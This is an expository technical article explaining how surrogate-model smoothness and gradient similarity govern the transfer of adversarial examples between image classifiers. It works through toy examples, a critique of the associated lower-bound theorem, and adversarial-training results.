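# Model smoothness and gradient similarity as an explanation of why training tricks help or hurt adversarial transfer

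## What the account claims and how it is measured

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most research uses image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture's pixel values and return a label such as "cat" or "truck". The alteration is usually too faint for a person to notice. Computers commonly store each colour value of a pixel as a number from 0 to 255, and a typical attack may change each number by at most 8, so a value of 120 stays between 112 and 128. Researchers call this limit the perturbation budget and write it as 8/255.

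Computing a good alteration normally takes full access to the model, which an outsider does not have. A transfer attack works without that access. Suppose a website screens uploaded photographs with a secret classifier. An attacker trains their own classifier on similar pictures, alters a photograph of a cat until that classifier labels it "dog", and uploads the result. The website's classifier often mislabels it too, even though it has a different architecture and the attacker has never seen its weights. The attacker's model is called the surrogate, and the website's model is called the target. The transfer success rate is the share of adversarial examples made on the surrogate that the target also misclassifies.

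How often adversarial examples transfer from a surrogate to a target depends heavily on how the attacker trained the surrogate. Some training tricks that make a classifier more accurate make it a worse surrogate. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) explains these differences with a two-factor account. The factors are how smooth the surrogate's loss is around an input and how well the surrogate's gradient lines up with the target's.

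### The attack and the two quantities

Both quantities come from the loss, a number that is high when a model gives the correct label a low probability. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to raise it. The input gradient, written $\nabla_x \ell$, lists how fast the loss changes as each pixel value increases. For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, it contains 3,072 numbers, three per pixel.

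Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack in this literature, uses the gradient over and over. It computes the gradient at the current picture and moves every pixel value a small step up or down, whichever raises the loss. It then pulls back any value that has left the perturbation budget or the range from 0 to 255, computes a fresh gradient at the new picture, and repeats. In symbols,

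$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{proj}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x_t, y))\big),$$

where $y$ is the correct label, $\alpha$ the step size and proj the pulling back. (Despite the name, the attack climbs.) In a transfer attack every one of these gradients comes from the surrogate, and the target sees only the finished picture.

Gradient similarity compares the surrogate $F$ with the target $G$ at the clean picture, before any step:

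$$S(F,G) = \frac{\nabla_x \ell_F \cdot \nabla_x \ell_G}{\|\nabla_x \ell_F\|\,\|\nabla_x \ell_G\|}.$$

Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular, and negative when they oppose each other. Measured values are low. Zhang and colleagues found 0.141 between a ResNet18 and a VGG16, two ordinarily trained networks with different architectures. That is well above chance, since the cosine between two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.02.

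Smoothness concerns the surrogate alone. The Hessian of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x^2 \ell$, is a square table of second derivatives, which record how each entry of the gradient changes as each pixel value changes. Its largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$ is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it bends upward most sharply. Averaged over pictures, it gives the measure:

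$$\sigma_F = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\lambda_{\max}(\nabla_x^2 \ell_F(x,y))\big].$$

A smaller $\sigma_F$ means a smoother model. When $\sigma_F$ is close to zero, the gradient at the clean picture still approximates the gradient some distance away reasonably well, but when it is large, the gradient can point in a very different direction after a step or two.

### A worked example in two dimensions

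In a toy example, a "picture" has only two values, $u$ and $v$, both 0 when clean. The target's loss rises by exactly $u$, so its gradient is $(1, 0)$ everywhere, and the target fails once $u$ passes 0.8. The attacker may move the picture up to a distance of 1 from its clean position. Each step moves the picture 0.25 along the surrogate's gradient, and if a step takes it outside the circle of radius 1, the attack pulls it back to the circle.

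Now let the surrogate's loss rise by $u + 0.1v + 10v^2$. At the clean point its gradient is $(1, 0.1)$, which has a cosine of 0.995 with the target's. But the gradient elsewhere is $(1,\ 0.1 + 20v)$, and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 20. The first step lands at $(0.25, 0.02)$, where the gradient is $(1, 0.6)$. The second lands at $(0.46, 0.15)$, where it is $(1, 3.2)$. From there the attack moves almost entirely along $v$, which has no effect on the target. The value of $u$ peaks at 0.57 after four steps, falls to 0.23 by the tenth and settles near 0.05. The attack still succeeds on the surrogate, raising its loss by about 10.

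A surrogate with no curvature still fails if its gradient points the wrong way. Greatly reducing curvature works when the starting gradient already points the right way and stays the same.

| Surrogate's loss | Largest eigenvalue | Cosine at the clean point | Where the attack settles | Rise in the target's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u + 0.1v + 10v^2$ | 20 | 0.995 | (0.05, 1.00) | 0.05 (fails) |
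| $0.28u + 0.96v$ | 0 | 0.28 | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 (fails) |
| $u + 0.1v + 0.25v^2$ | 0.5 | 0.995 | (0.98, 0.19) | 0.98 (succeeds) |

Two details of the example carry over to real networks. First, the surrogate's curvature hurts transfer only because the target lacks it. If both models curved the same way, the attack would transfer well. Second, a cruder attack would have transferred better. One full-length step along the curved surrogate's gradient at the starting point lands at about $(0.995, 0.10)$ and fools the target. The harm from curvature therefore depends on how thoroughly the attack optimizes against the surrogate.

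### Where the idea came from

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, found that transfer is lopsided. They ran five-step attacks between classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Examples made on a DenseNet-121 fooled a VGG-13 58.7% of the time, while examples made on the VGG-13 fooled the DenseNet-121 only 15.9% of the time. A cosine is the same in both directions, so similarity alone cannot produce such a gap. Some of it could come from one target being easier to fool than the other. But with a single target, a ResNet-18, the DenseNet-121 still reached 63.8% and the VGG-13 only 26.8%, so much of the difference must lie with the surrogate. (The VGG-13 did better against this target with one big step, 35.5%, much as the curved surrogate does in the toy example. Wu and colleagues put that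 down to differences in architecture, not curvature.)

They attributed poor transfer to a network's loss being bumpy at close range, which makes its gradient at any one point partly noise. To test this, they added random noise to many copies of a picture and averaged the gradients. Across 5,000 pictures, the averaged gradient had a higher cosine similarity with the target's gradient than the raw one did, and the similarity grew with the number of copies. For attacks transferred from the DenseNet-121 to a ResNet-152, following averaged gradients raised the success rate from 50.1% to 80.6% with the same number of gradient computations. This is good evidence that local roughness hurts transfer, though they did not compute curvature. Smoothing the surrogate's loss also improved its gradient alignment with the target, so the two factors are not cleanly separate.

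The cosine got its theoretical footing from Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*. If the loss is close to linear over the distance of the attack, an attack of length $\varepsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient raises the target's loss by about

$$\Delta \ell_G \approx \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell_G\|\; S(F,G).$$

The size of the target's gradient limits how much an attack of a given length can increase the target's loss, and the cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients is the fraction of that maximum that an attack built on the surrogate achieves. A third quantity is the variability of the surrogate's loss, which is how much its loss at a given attack point varies when it is retrained on fresh samples of data.

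Demontis and colleagues measured all three on two problems, telling handwritten eights from nines and telling malicious Android apps from legitimate ones. They trained several types of classifier, each in a simple, strongly regularized version and in a complex one. Simple surrogates had less variable losses and transferred better on average, and the difference was statistically significant for each type they tested on the digits. Higher cosines were associated with more successful transfer. However, the classifiers were tiny by present standards; the neural networks in the digit experiment had two hidden layers of 50 units each. Variability between training runs is also not the same as curvature around a picture. Zhang and colleagues argue that the two are connected because a smoother loss has fewer and wider peaks within reach of the attack, which leaves the loss less room to vary.

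Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, proved a lower bound on transfer that involves both model smoothness and gradient similarity. They wanted to build a defensive ensemble, a group of models that vote, in which an example that fools one member does not fool the others. Earlier defences had tried to make the members' gradients perpendicular. They pointed out that this is not enough, since two rough decision boundaries can run arbitrarily close together while their gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere. They therefore trained ensembles with one penalty on gradient similarity and another on roughness. In tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three standard sets of small images, these ensembles withstood attacks better than six existing kinds of ensemble, and both penalties contributed.

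In the defensive ensemble of *TRS*, smoothness makes perpendicular gradients block transfer reliably, whereas for an attacker whose surrogate is reasonably well aligned, it keeps the alignment useful for longer. In the toy example, the flat surrogate with a cosine of 0.28 fails predictably, and the gently curved one with a cosine of 0.995 succeeds predictably.

Zhang and colleagues studied the same two factors from the attacker's side and asked how each training trick affects them. They also measured smoothness differently. *TRS* defines it by the fastest change of the gradient between any two possible inputs, a worst case that is hard to measure for a deep network. Zhang and colleagues instead use the average largest eigenvalue, which can be estimated from a sample of images.

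### What the account predicts

For an accurate surrogate and an attack that works on it, the surrogate's smoothness and its gradient similarity to the target should together largely determine the transfer success rate. Transfer should rise if a trick makes the surrogate smoother without changing the similarity, and fall if it reduces the similarity without changing smoothness. A trick that improves both should help more than one that improves only one of them by the same amount, and a trick that worsens both should clearly reduce transfer. The trick's effect on accuracy should matter little once accuracy is high.

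When smoothness and similarity move in opposite directions, the account alone does not predict whether transfer will improve or worsen. It does suggest that if smoothness improves quickly and then levels off while similarity keeps falling, transfer should first rise and then fall as the trick is applied more strongly. The balance should also depend on the perturbation budget. Within 4/255, the attack stays close to the clean image, so its starting direction matters most. Within 16/255, the gradient has more room to change, so smoothness should matter more.

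This makes some tests more informative than others. When a trick raises one factor and lowers the other, almost any outcome can be explained afterward as a trade-off. Tricks that move both factors in the same direction, or move only one, are better tests because their results could contradict the account. Finding two surrogates with nearly the same smoothness and gradient similarity but very different success against the same target would also count against it.

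Zhang and colleagues also propose the distribution-shift hypothesis, that training on altered images or labels makes a surrogate's gradients less similar to those of models trained on the original data. Either this hypothesis or the claim that smoothness and similarity govern transfer could be false while the other is true.

The two conditions matter because a surrogate can fail for more basic reasons. If it often mislabels clean pictures, it has not learned the target's task. If the attack cannot fool even the surrogate, there is little reason to expect it to fool another model. Zhang and colleagues' definition of a successful transfer covers both cases by requiring both models to label the clean picture correctly and the altered one wrongly. They varied the training while trying to keep accuracy and attack strength at acceptable levels. Across the sixteen surrogate settings in their main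 comparison, test accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 96.1% on one dataset and from 96.0% to 98.0% on the other, so low accuracy can hardly explain large differences in transfer there.

### The common experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested every trick with the same procedure on two ten-class image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet. They trained the CIFAR-10 surrogates from scratch. For ImageNette, they took networks already trained on all of ImageNet and trained them further on the ten classes (fine-tuning). The baseline for both datasets is standard training, without augmentation, adversarial examples or added penalties.

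| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Image size | 32 × 32 | 224 × 224 |
| Surrogate | ResNet18, 200 passes through the data | ResNet50, fine-tuned for 50 passes |
| Targets | ResNet50, VGG16, InceptionV3, DenseNet121 | VGG16, DenseNet121, MobileNetV2, Xception |
| Baseline test accuracy | 94.4% | 96.7% |
| Baseline transfer at 4/255 | 42.3–70.7% | 7.6–17.5% |
| Baseline transfer at 8/255 | 71.4–93.0% | 18.3–42.7% |
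| Baseline transfer at 16/255 | 90.6–98.6% | 44.1–81.4% |

The transfer figures are for untargeted PGD attacks, which succeed if they produce any wrong label, and each range runs from the hardest of the four target models to the easiest. Zhang and colleagues also ran targeted attacks, which must produce one chosen wrong label and succeed less often. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, the baseline untargeted success rate is already near its maximum, so a helpful trick can raise it only slightly, while a harmful one can lower it a lot. On ImageNette at 4/255, the baseline is so low that a harmful trick can lower it only slightly.

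The tricks fall into three groups. Mixup, CutMix, Cutout and label smoothing alter the training images or their labels. Four others penalize gradients, two with respect to the input and two, including sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), with respect to the network's weights. Adversarial training uses adversarial examples as training data. Most tricks come in five strengths. Mixup, for instance, blends training images with a probability of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. Adversarial training comes in seven budgets.

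A training budget and the attack's perturbation budget are on different scales. The training budget limits the total Euclidean length of the change to a picture, with values from 0.01 to 1 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.05 to 5 on ImageNette, while the perturbation budget limits the change to each pixel value separately. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attack at 8/255 can change a CIFAR-10 picture by a total length of about 1.7, which is more than the largest training budget on that dataset.

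For each setting, Zhang and colleagues trained only three surrogates, each from a different random seed, and reported the average with an error bar. For standard training on CIFAR-10, the success rate against the ResNet50 at 8/255 was 79.9% with an error bar of 3.4 points, so a gap of two or three points between tricks means little by itself, though a gap of twenty would be meaningful.

They repeated the untargeted attacks with AutoAttack, which combines gradient-based and gradient-free attacks. Training can leave a surrogate with gradients that mislead PGD, and the surrogate would then look like a poor source of adversarial examples when the attack was actually weak. Misleading gradients don't affect the gradient-free attacks, so including them helps check for this problem.

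On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AutoAttack examples made on the baseline surrogate fooled the four targets between 54.5% and 80.5% of the time, well below the PGD figures. On ImageNette the two attacks performed about equally well. The CIFAR-10 gap may arise because AutoAttack accepts any example that fools the surrogate, whereas PGD keeps increasing the surrogate's loss. Demontis and colleagues note that examples which a surrogate misclassifies with high confidence tend to transfer better. AutoAttack is therefore most useful here for checking whether the surrogates rank the same under a different attack.

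## The theorem behind the account and what it can show

The two factors come from a theorem by Zhang and colleagues, which gives a lower bound on the probability that an adversarial example transfers. The bound depends on the surrogate's smoothness and its gradient similarity to the target. The proof closely follows the one in *TRS* and mainly changes the definition of smoothness. The theorem gives a reason to measure both quantities, but the bound is far too loose to predict how often an attack will succeed.

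### The statement

The attack turns a clean picture $x$ with correct label $y$ into $x+\delta$. In the theorem, the budget $\varepsilon$ limits the total Euclidean length of $\delta$, not the change to each pixel value, though the result extends to per-pixel budgets. The other symbols are:

- $\gamma_F$ and $\gamma_G$, the shares of clean pictures that the surrogate and the target mislabel;
- $\alpha$, the largest share of altered pictures that fail to fool the surrogate;
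- $\underline{S}$, the lowest gradient similarity between the two models at any clean picture;
- $\bar\sigma_F$ and $\bar\sigma_G$, the largest curvature of each model's loss at any clean picture.

The bound is

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \;\ge\; 1-\gamma_F-\gamma_G-\alpha-\frac{\varepsilon(1+\alpha)-\big(c_F-\varepsilon\sqrt{2-2\underline{S}}\big)(1-\alpha)}{\varepsilon-c_G}.$$

The constants $c_F$ and $c_G$ come from two expressions that take a value at each picture:

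$$f=\frac{\min_{y'\neq y}\ell_F(x+\delta,y')-\ell_F(x,y)-\bar\sigma_F\varepsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla_x\ell_F(x,y)\|},\qquad
g=\frac{\min_{y'\neq y}\ell_G(x+\delta,y')-\ell_G(x,y)+\bar\sigma_G\varepsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla_x\ell_G(x,y)\|}.$$

Here $y'$ ranges over the wrong labels. The constant $c_F$ is the smallest value of $f$ over all images, $c_G$ is the largest value of $g$, and the bound holds only if $c_G<\varepsilon$.

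Both constants are distances in the direction of a model's gradient. For an attack to fool the surrogate, $\delta$ must move the picture at least $c_F$ along the surrogate's gradient. Moving any picture $c_G$ along the target's gradient is enough to fool the target. The proof works out how much of the movement along one gradient must also be movement along the other.

### The proof

A transfer succeeds only if four things happen: both models label the clean picture correctly, and both mislabel the altered one. The probability that all four happen is at least one minus the sum of the probabilities that each fails, a rule known as the union bound. This gives

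$$\Pr(\text{transfer})\ge 1-\gamma_F-\gamma_G-\alpha-\Pr(G(x+\delta)=y).$$

Only the last term is hard to control, the probability that the target still labels the altered picture correctly.

A second-order Taylor expansion connects that probability to gradients and curvature. For the target,

$$\ell_G(x+\delta,y)=\ell_G(x,y)+\delta\cdot\nabla_x\ell_G(x,y)+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian at some point on the line between $x$ and $x+\delta$. If the curvature never exceeds $\bar\sigma_G$ in size, the last term lies between $-\bar\sigma_G\varepsilon^2/2$ and $+\bar\sigma_G\varepsilon^2/2$. A model predicts the label with the lowest loss, so the target errs once its loss on the correct label reaches its loss on some wrong label. Taking the value of the last term that is worst for the attacker and dividing by the length of the gradient gives a sufficient condition: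 the target errs if the push along its gradient is at least $g$. For the surrogate, the same expansion with the opposite extreme gives a necessary condition: if the surrogate errs, the push along its gradient was at least $f$.

Gradient similarity links the two pushes. Let $u_F$ and $u_G$ be the two gradients scaled to length 1. By the law of cosines, the distance between their tips is $\sqrt{2-2S}$, where $S$ is their cosine. A perturbation no longer than $\varepsilon$ can therefore lose at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{2-2S}$ when measured along $u_G$ instead of $u_F$:

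$$\delta\cdot u_G\;\ge\;\delta\cdot u_F-\varepsilon\sqrt{2-2S}.$$

In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the well-aligned surrogates had a cosine of 0.995 with the target. The square root is 0.1, so a push of 1 along such a surrogate's gradient guarantees a push of at least 0.9 along the target's. For the flat surrogate, with a cosine of 0.28, the square root is 1.2 and the guarantee drops to −0.2. The actual push was higher, at 0.28, because the inequality holds for every possible $\delta$, including ones much less favourable than a step straight along the surrogate's gradient.

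Let $Z$ be the component of the perturbation $\delta$ along the target's gradient, and let $t = c_F-\varepsilon\sqrt{2-2\underline{S}}$. For at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of images, the attack fools the surrogate and $Z \ge t$. For the rest, $Z \ge -\varepsilon$ because $\delta$ has length at most $\varepsilon$. The average of $Z$ is therefore at least $-\varepsilon\alpha+t(1-\alpha)$.

The last step turns this average into a probability. Consider a function equal to 1 when $Z<c_G$, where the target might survive, and 0 otherwise. Its average is the probability that $Z<c_G$. The straight line

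$$h(Z)=\frac{\varepsilon-Z}{\varepsilon-c_G}$$

falls from 1 at $Z=c_G$ to 0 at $Z=\varepsilon$, and it never dips below that function between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The average of the line is therefore at least as large as the probability. Substituting the lower limit on the average of $Z$ produces the fraction in the theorem.

Zhang and colleagues later corrected this step. Their original proof cited Markov's inequality, which uses a quantity's average to limit how often it can be large. The inequality requires a quantity that is never negative, so it does not apply directly to $Z$, which can be negative. The current version writes out the straight line instead and reaches the same final formula. Applying Markov's inequality to $\varepsilon-Z$, which is never negative, would also have worked.

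### Where the factors enter

Similarity appears only in the square root. As $\underline{S}$ rises from 0 to 1, the root falls from 1.41 to 0 and the bound rises. Zhang and colleagues summarize this dependence as $C-k\sqrt{1-\underline{S}}$, with $C$ and $k$ positive. The surrogate's smoothness appears only in $c_F$. A smaller $\bar\sigma_F$ makes $c_F$ larger, which also raises the bound.

The Taylor expansion also gives a reason to expect smoothness to matter more for larger attacks. The gradient term grows in proportion to the attack's length and the curvature term grows with its square, so doubling the length doubles the curvature term relative to the gradient term. Attacks can also be longer on larger images. An ImageNette picture has 49 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so an attack at 8/255 can be seven times as long, with a Euclidean length of about 12.2 instead of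 1.7. If the ratio of curvature to gradient is the same on both datasets, the curvature term at these lengths is seven times as large relative to the gradient term on ImageNette.

Error rates and attack failures also reduce the bound, and failures have an especially large effect because $\alpha$ appears in it three times. With perfect similarity, $c_F=\varepsilon$, and $c_G=0$, each percentage point of failure on the surrogate lowers the bound by three points. This is one reason the account covers only accurate surrogates and attacks that work on them.

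### Putting numbers into the bound

The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from Zhang and colleagues. Suppose the attack always fools the surrogate, so that $\alpha=0$, and each model mislabels 5% of clean pictures. Let the similarity be 0.141, the average that they measured between a ResNet18 and a VGG16, and suppose, generously, that it never falls below this average at any picture. The bound becomes

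$$0.90-\frac{\varepsilon-c_F+1.31\,\varepsilon}{\varepsilon-c_G}.$$

When the attack always works, $c_F$ cannot exceed $\varepsilon$, because no perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ can push farther than $\varepsilon$ in any direction. If $c_G$ is zero or more, the fraction is therefore at least 1.31, and the theorem's lower bound is at most −0.41. This bound is uninformative because a probability is never below zero. In the experiments, attacks from a standard ResNet18 fooled the VGG16 71.4% of the time at 8/255.

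The bound would be informative only if similarity were much higher. The table uses the same 5% error rates and most favourable constants, $c_F=\varepsilon$ and $c_G=0$.

| Lowest similarity at any picture | $\sqrt{2-2\underline{S}}$ | Lower bound on transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | −0.51 |
| 0.141 | 1.31 | −0.41 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| 0.595 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
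| 1 | 0 | 0.90 |

The bound is positive only if the similarity exceeds about 0.6 for every picture. Guaranteeing a success rate of 50% would require a similarity of 0.92.

Transfer can be likely even when the bound is negative. Under the table's assumptions, the attack must move its full length along the surrogate's gradient. A similarity of 0.141 then gives a push of $0.141\,\varepsilon$ along the target's gradient, and with $c_G=0$ any positive push fools the target. Transfer would succeed at least 90% of the time, yet the theorem's bound is −0.41. About two-thirds of the gap comes from the straight line in the last step of the proof. Even if the proof used the true push of $0.141\,\varepsilon$, that line would allow the attack to fail 86% of the time, and the bound would be only 0.04. The rest comes from the inequality linking the two pushes, which allows for a push of $-0.31\,\varepsilon$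 here.

A simpler test is to attack a model with its own adversarial examples. The surrogate and target are then the same, so the similarity is exactly 1. Suppose the attack always works and the model has a 5% error rate, which makes the true success rate 95%. For a single model, $f$ can never exceed $g$, so $c_F$ cannot exceed $c_G$, and the fraction $(\varepsilon-c_F)/(\varepsilon-c_G)$ is at least 1. The bound is therefore at most −0.10, so the theorem gives no positive guarantee even in this easiest case of transfer.

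The problem lies in the constants. $c_F$ equals $\varepsilon$ only if the attack barely fools the surrogate on every picture. A strong attack usually leaves the surrogate confident in the wrong label, so the loss on that label is close to zero. This makes both the numerator of $f$ and $c_F$ negative. With $c_G$ at zero or more, the bound is then negative at any similarity, and so is the constant $C$ in the summary formula. The theorem therefore gives a higher bound for attacks that barely succeed, whereas Demontis and colleagues found that confidently misclassified examples tend to transfer better.

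A few pictures classified correctly with high confidence can push $c_G$ above $\varepsilon$, where the theorem no longer applies. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classifiers, shrinks toward zero as the probability a model gives the correct label approaches one. Since $g$ divides by the length of the gradient, it can become large at these pictures, and $c_G$ is the largest $g$ at any picture. Zhang and colleagues argue that $c_G$ is small because the target's gradients are relatively long and its curvature is small, but this is doubtful for the pictures that determine $c_G$.

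The attacker couldn't use the bound to predict which attacks will succeed, because computing $c_G$ requires the target's loss on the altered pictures. Anyone who knows those losses for every label already knows which attacks succeeded.

### Curvature between the pictures

The Taylor expansion uses the Hessian at a point between the clean picture and the altered one. Zhang and colleagues define $\bar\sigma_F$ as the largest curvature at clean pictures only, so it may not bound the curvature between the two. For example, a loss of $10v^4$ has no curvature at $v=0$ but a curvature of 30 at $v=0.5$. If the clean picture is at $v=0$, this loss would appear perfectly smooth there, even though an attack moving along $v$ would soon reach high curvature.

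*TRS* avoids this problem because its worst-case limit $\beta$ covers every possible input. Zhang and colleagues point out that their measure is never larger than $\beta$ and present the result as a tighter bound, but a smaller number gives a valid bound only if it still covers the curvature the attack encounters. Defining $\bar\sigma_F$ as the largest curvature within distance $\varepsilon$ of any clean picture could repair the proof, though this quantity would be much harder to measure. The definition must also count both upward and downward curvature, because the condition for the target depends on how sharply its loss can bend downward, and the largest positive eigenvalue alone does not limit that.

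Another gap between the theorem and the experiments is that the theorem uses the lowest similarity and the largest curvature at any picture, while the experiments report averages. A single picture with perpendicular gradients would move the guarantee to the top row of the table, even if the average similarity were high.

### Gradient size as a third quantity

The length of the surrogate's gradient appears in the denominator of $f$, so it affects the bound along with smoothness and similarity. Training also changes this length. Longer gradients raise $c_F$ toward zero if the numerator is negative and lower $c_F$ if it is positive.

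Gradient size also complicates the measurement of smoothness. Multiplying a loss by a positive constant multiplies its gradient, its Hessian and the Hessian's largest eigenvalue by the same constant. But the constant cancels in $f$, and the gradient's direction stays the same everywhere, so PGD, which uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, follows exactly the same path.

In the two-dimensional example, the badly curved surrogate had a loss of $u+0.1v+10v^2$ and an eigenvalue of 20. Multiplying its loss by 0.025 reduces the eigenvalue to 0.5, the same value as for the gently curved surrogate whose attack succeeded. But the attack on the rescaled surrogate still ends at $(0.05, 1.00)$ and fails to fool the target. How much the path bends depends on the curvature relative to the length of the gradient, and the eigenvalue measures only the curvature.

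Some training tricks make gradients much shorter, although real training does not multiply the whole loss by one constant. These tricks may lower the measured eigenvalue more than they straighten the attack's path. When such a trick improves smoothness but not transfer, possible explanations include lower gradient similarity and shorter gradients. Reporting the eigenvalue divided by the gradient length would help distinguish between them.

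### The upper bound

*TRS* also gives an upper bound on transfer. It assumes that no gradient of either model is longer than $B$ and that curvature never exceeds $\beta$. Let $\ell_{\min}$ be the smallest loss that either model gives to any wrong label on a clean picture, $\bar S$ the highest gradient similarity at any picture, and $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ the two models' average losses on clean pictures. Then

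$$\Pr(\text{transfer})\;\le\;\frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{K},\qquad K=\ell_{\min}-\varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+\bar S}{2}}\right)-\beta\varepsilon^2,$$

provided that $K$ is positive.

The reasoning resembles the proof of the lower bound. To fool a model, the attack must raise the loss on the correct label to at least the loss on some wrong label. The wrong label's loss starts at $\ell_{\min}$ or more, and the attack can lower it by at most $\varepsilon B$ plus a curvature term. To fool both models, a single $\delta$ must raise both losses on the correct label. The more the two gradients diverge, the shorter their sum, and the less $\delta$ can raise the sum of the two losses. If the attack still fools both models, at least one of them must have had a loss of $K$ or more on the clean image. Accurate, confident models rarely have such losses. For each model, the probability of one is at most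 the average loss divided by $K$.

This bound is also weak for strong attacks. Reducing the similarity from 1 to 0 lowers the factor in the large brackets only from 2 to 1.71. With no curvature and clean losses near zero, an attack shorter than $\ell_{\min}/(2B)$ cannot fool either model. If the gradients are perpendicular, the bound stops applying at $\ell_{\min}/(1.71B)$, which is only 17% longer. The bound is therefore informative about transfer only over a narrow range of attack lengths.

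Smoothness matters more for the two-factor account. Smoother models have a smaller $\beta$, which makes $K$ larger and lowers the upper bound. *TRS* uses the same $\beta$ for both models, but the argument also works with separate limits if their average replaces $\beta$, so making only the surrogate smoother also lowers the upper bound. Greater smoothness also raises the lower bound. It therefore narrows the range of possible success rates, but the two bounds do not imply that a smoother surrogate transfers better.

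That prediction depends on PGD finding its perturbation by repeatedly following the surrogate's gradient. The theorem doesn't account for this process, since it applies to any $\delta$ within the budget that fools the surrogate, however the attacker found it. It gives a reason to measure smoothness and similarity, but the claim that they largely determine transfer has to rest on the experiments.

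## Adversarial training: a little helps, a lot hurts

Adversarial training is a defence. It trains a classifier on adversarial examples with their correct labels, so that small alterations stop fooling it. For each batch of pictures, the procedure runs a short PGD attack on the network as it stands, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures. The next batch gets a fresh attack on the updated network. In symbols, training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimize

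$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon_{\text{train}}}\ell_\theta(x_i+\delta,\,y_i),$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ is the training budget. A budget of zero gives standard training.

Adversarial examples made on surrogates adversarially trained with very small perturbation budgets transfer better than those made on standard surrogates, but training with large budgets loses much or all of this gain. Zhang and colleagues developed the two-factor account to explain this pattern.

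### The small-budget effect

*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) compared ten versions of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, with training budgets from 0 to 5. These budgets are small. A 224 by 224 image has 150,528 pixel values, so a budget of 0.1 spread evenly changes each value by about 0.07 on the scale from 0 to 255, and a budget of 5 changes each by about 3.3. The attacks had a budget of 16/255, which let them change each value by up to 16 on the same scale, about 240 times as much as the training budget of 0.1.

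They focused on targeted attacks, taking 1,000 images from different classes and assigning each a random wrong label as the target. The attack ran for 300 steps and resembled PGD, with three additions meant to improve transfer: it randomly resized and flipped the image at each step, blurred the gradient, and carried over momentum from earlier steps.

| Target | Training budget 0 | Training budget 0.1 | Training budget 1 |
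|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet50V2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| MobileNetV2 | 22.9% | 52.5% | 47.2% |
| DenseNet121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| EfficientNetB4 | 39.6% | 68.9% | 53.6% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Like the ResNet50 surrogate, the first five targets are convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters. Across all eight convolutional targets, the average success rate rose from 43% to 73% at a training budget of 0.1, then fell to 57% at a budget of 1 and kept falling at larger budgets. ViT and CLIP are transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, and CLIP learned from captioned pictures instead of ImageNet labels. Attacks built on standard surrogates almost never fooled either one. The best training budget was also higher for attacking transformers than for attacking convolutional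 networks.

The training budget at which transfer peaked also depended on the attack, so the line between "a little" and "a lot" is not fixed by the surrogate alone. The figures in the table come from attacks that raised the surrogate's raw score for the chosen label. When Springer and colleagues used cross-entropy loss instead, a training budget of 1 beat 0.1 against six of the eight convolutional targets. The average success rate was 13% with the standard surrogate, 54% at a budget of 0.1 and 61% at a budget of 1.

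The exact position of the peak is uncertain because all ten surrogates had the same architecture and each budget had only one network. The gain is unlikely to be chance, since it appeared against every target. Untargeted attacks also benefited, as did attacks on CIFAR-10, though by less.

### How adversarial training smooths the loss

Zhang and colleagues explain the gain by splitting the adversarial loss at a picture into two parts:

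$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon_{\text{train}}}\ell(x+\delta)=\ell(x)+\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon_{\text{train}}}\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)\Big].$$

The first part is the ordinary training loss. The bracket is how far the loss can climb within the training budget. If the clean picture sits at a local minimum of the loss, the gradient there is zero, and a Taylor expansion leaves curvature as the leading term:

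$$\Big[\cdots\Big]\approx\tfrac12\,\lambda_{\max}\,\varepsilon_{\text{train}}^2.$$

Training that lowers the bracketed term must then lower the largest eigenvalue, which makes the surrogate smoother. Doubling the training budget quadruples the weight of this penalty.

The assumption of a local minimum is awkward. If the gradient really were zero, PGD would have no direction for its first step and gradient similarity would be undefined. With a nonzero gradient, the bracket is at most about

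$$\varepsilon_{\text{train}}\|\nabla_x\ell\|+\tfrac12\,\lambda_{\max}\,\varepsilon_{\text{train}}^2,$$

and the gradient term is the larger one whenever the training budget is below $2\|\nabla_x\ell\|/\lambda_{\max}$. Very mild adversarial training may therefore work mainly by shortening gradients, in which case the measured eigenvalue may overstate the useful smoothing.

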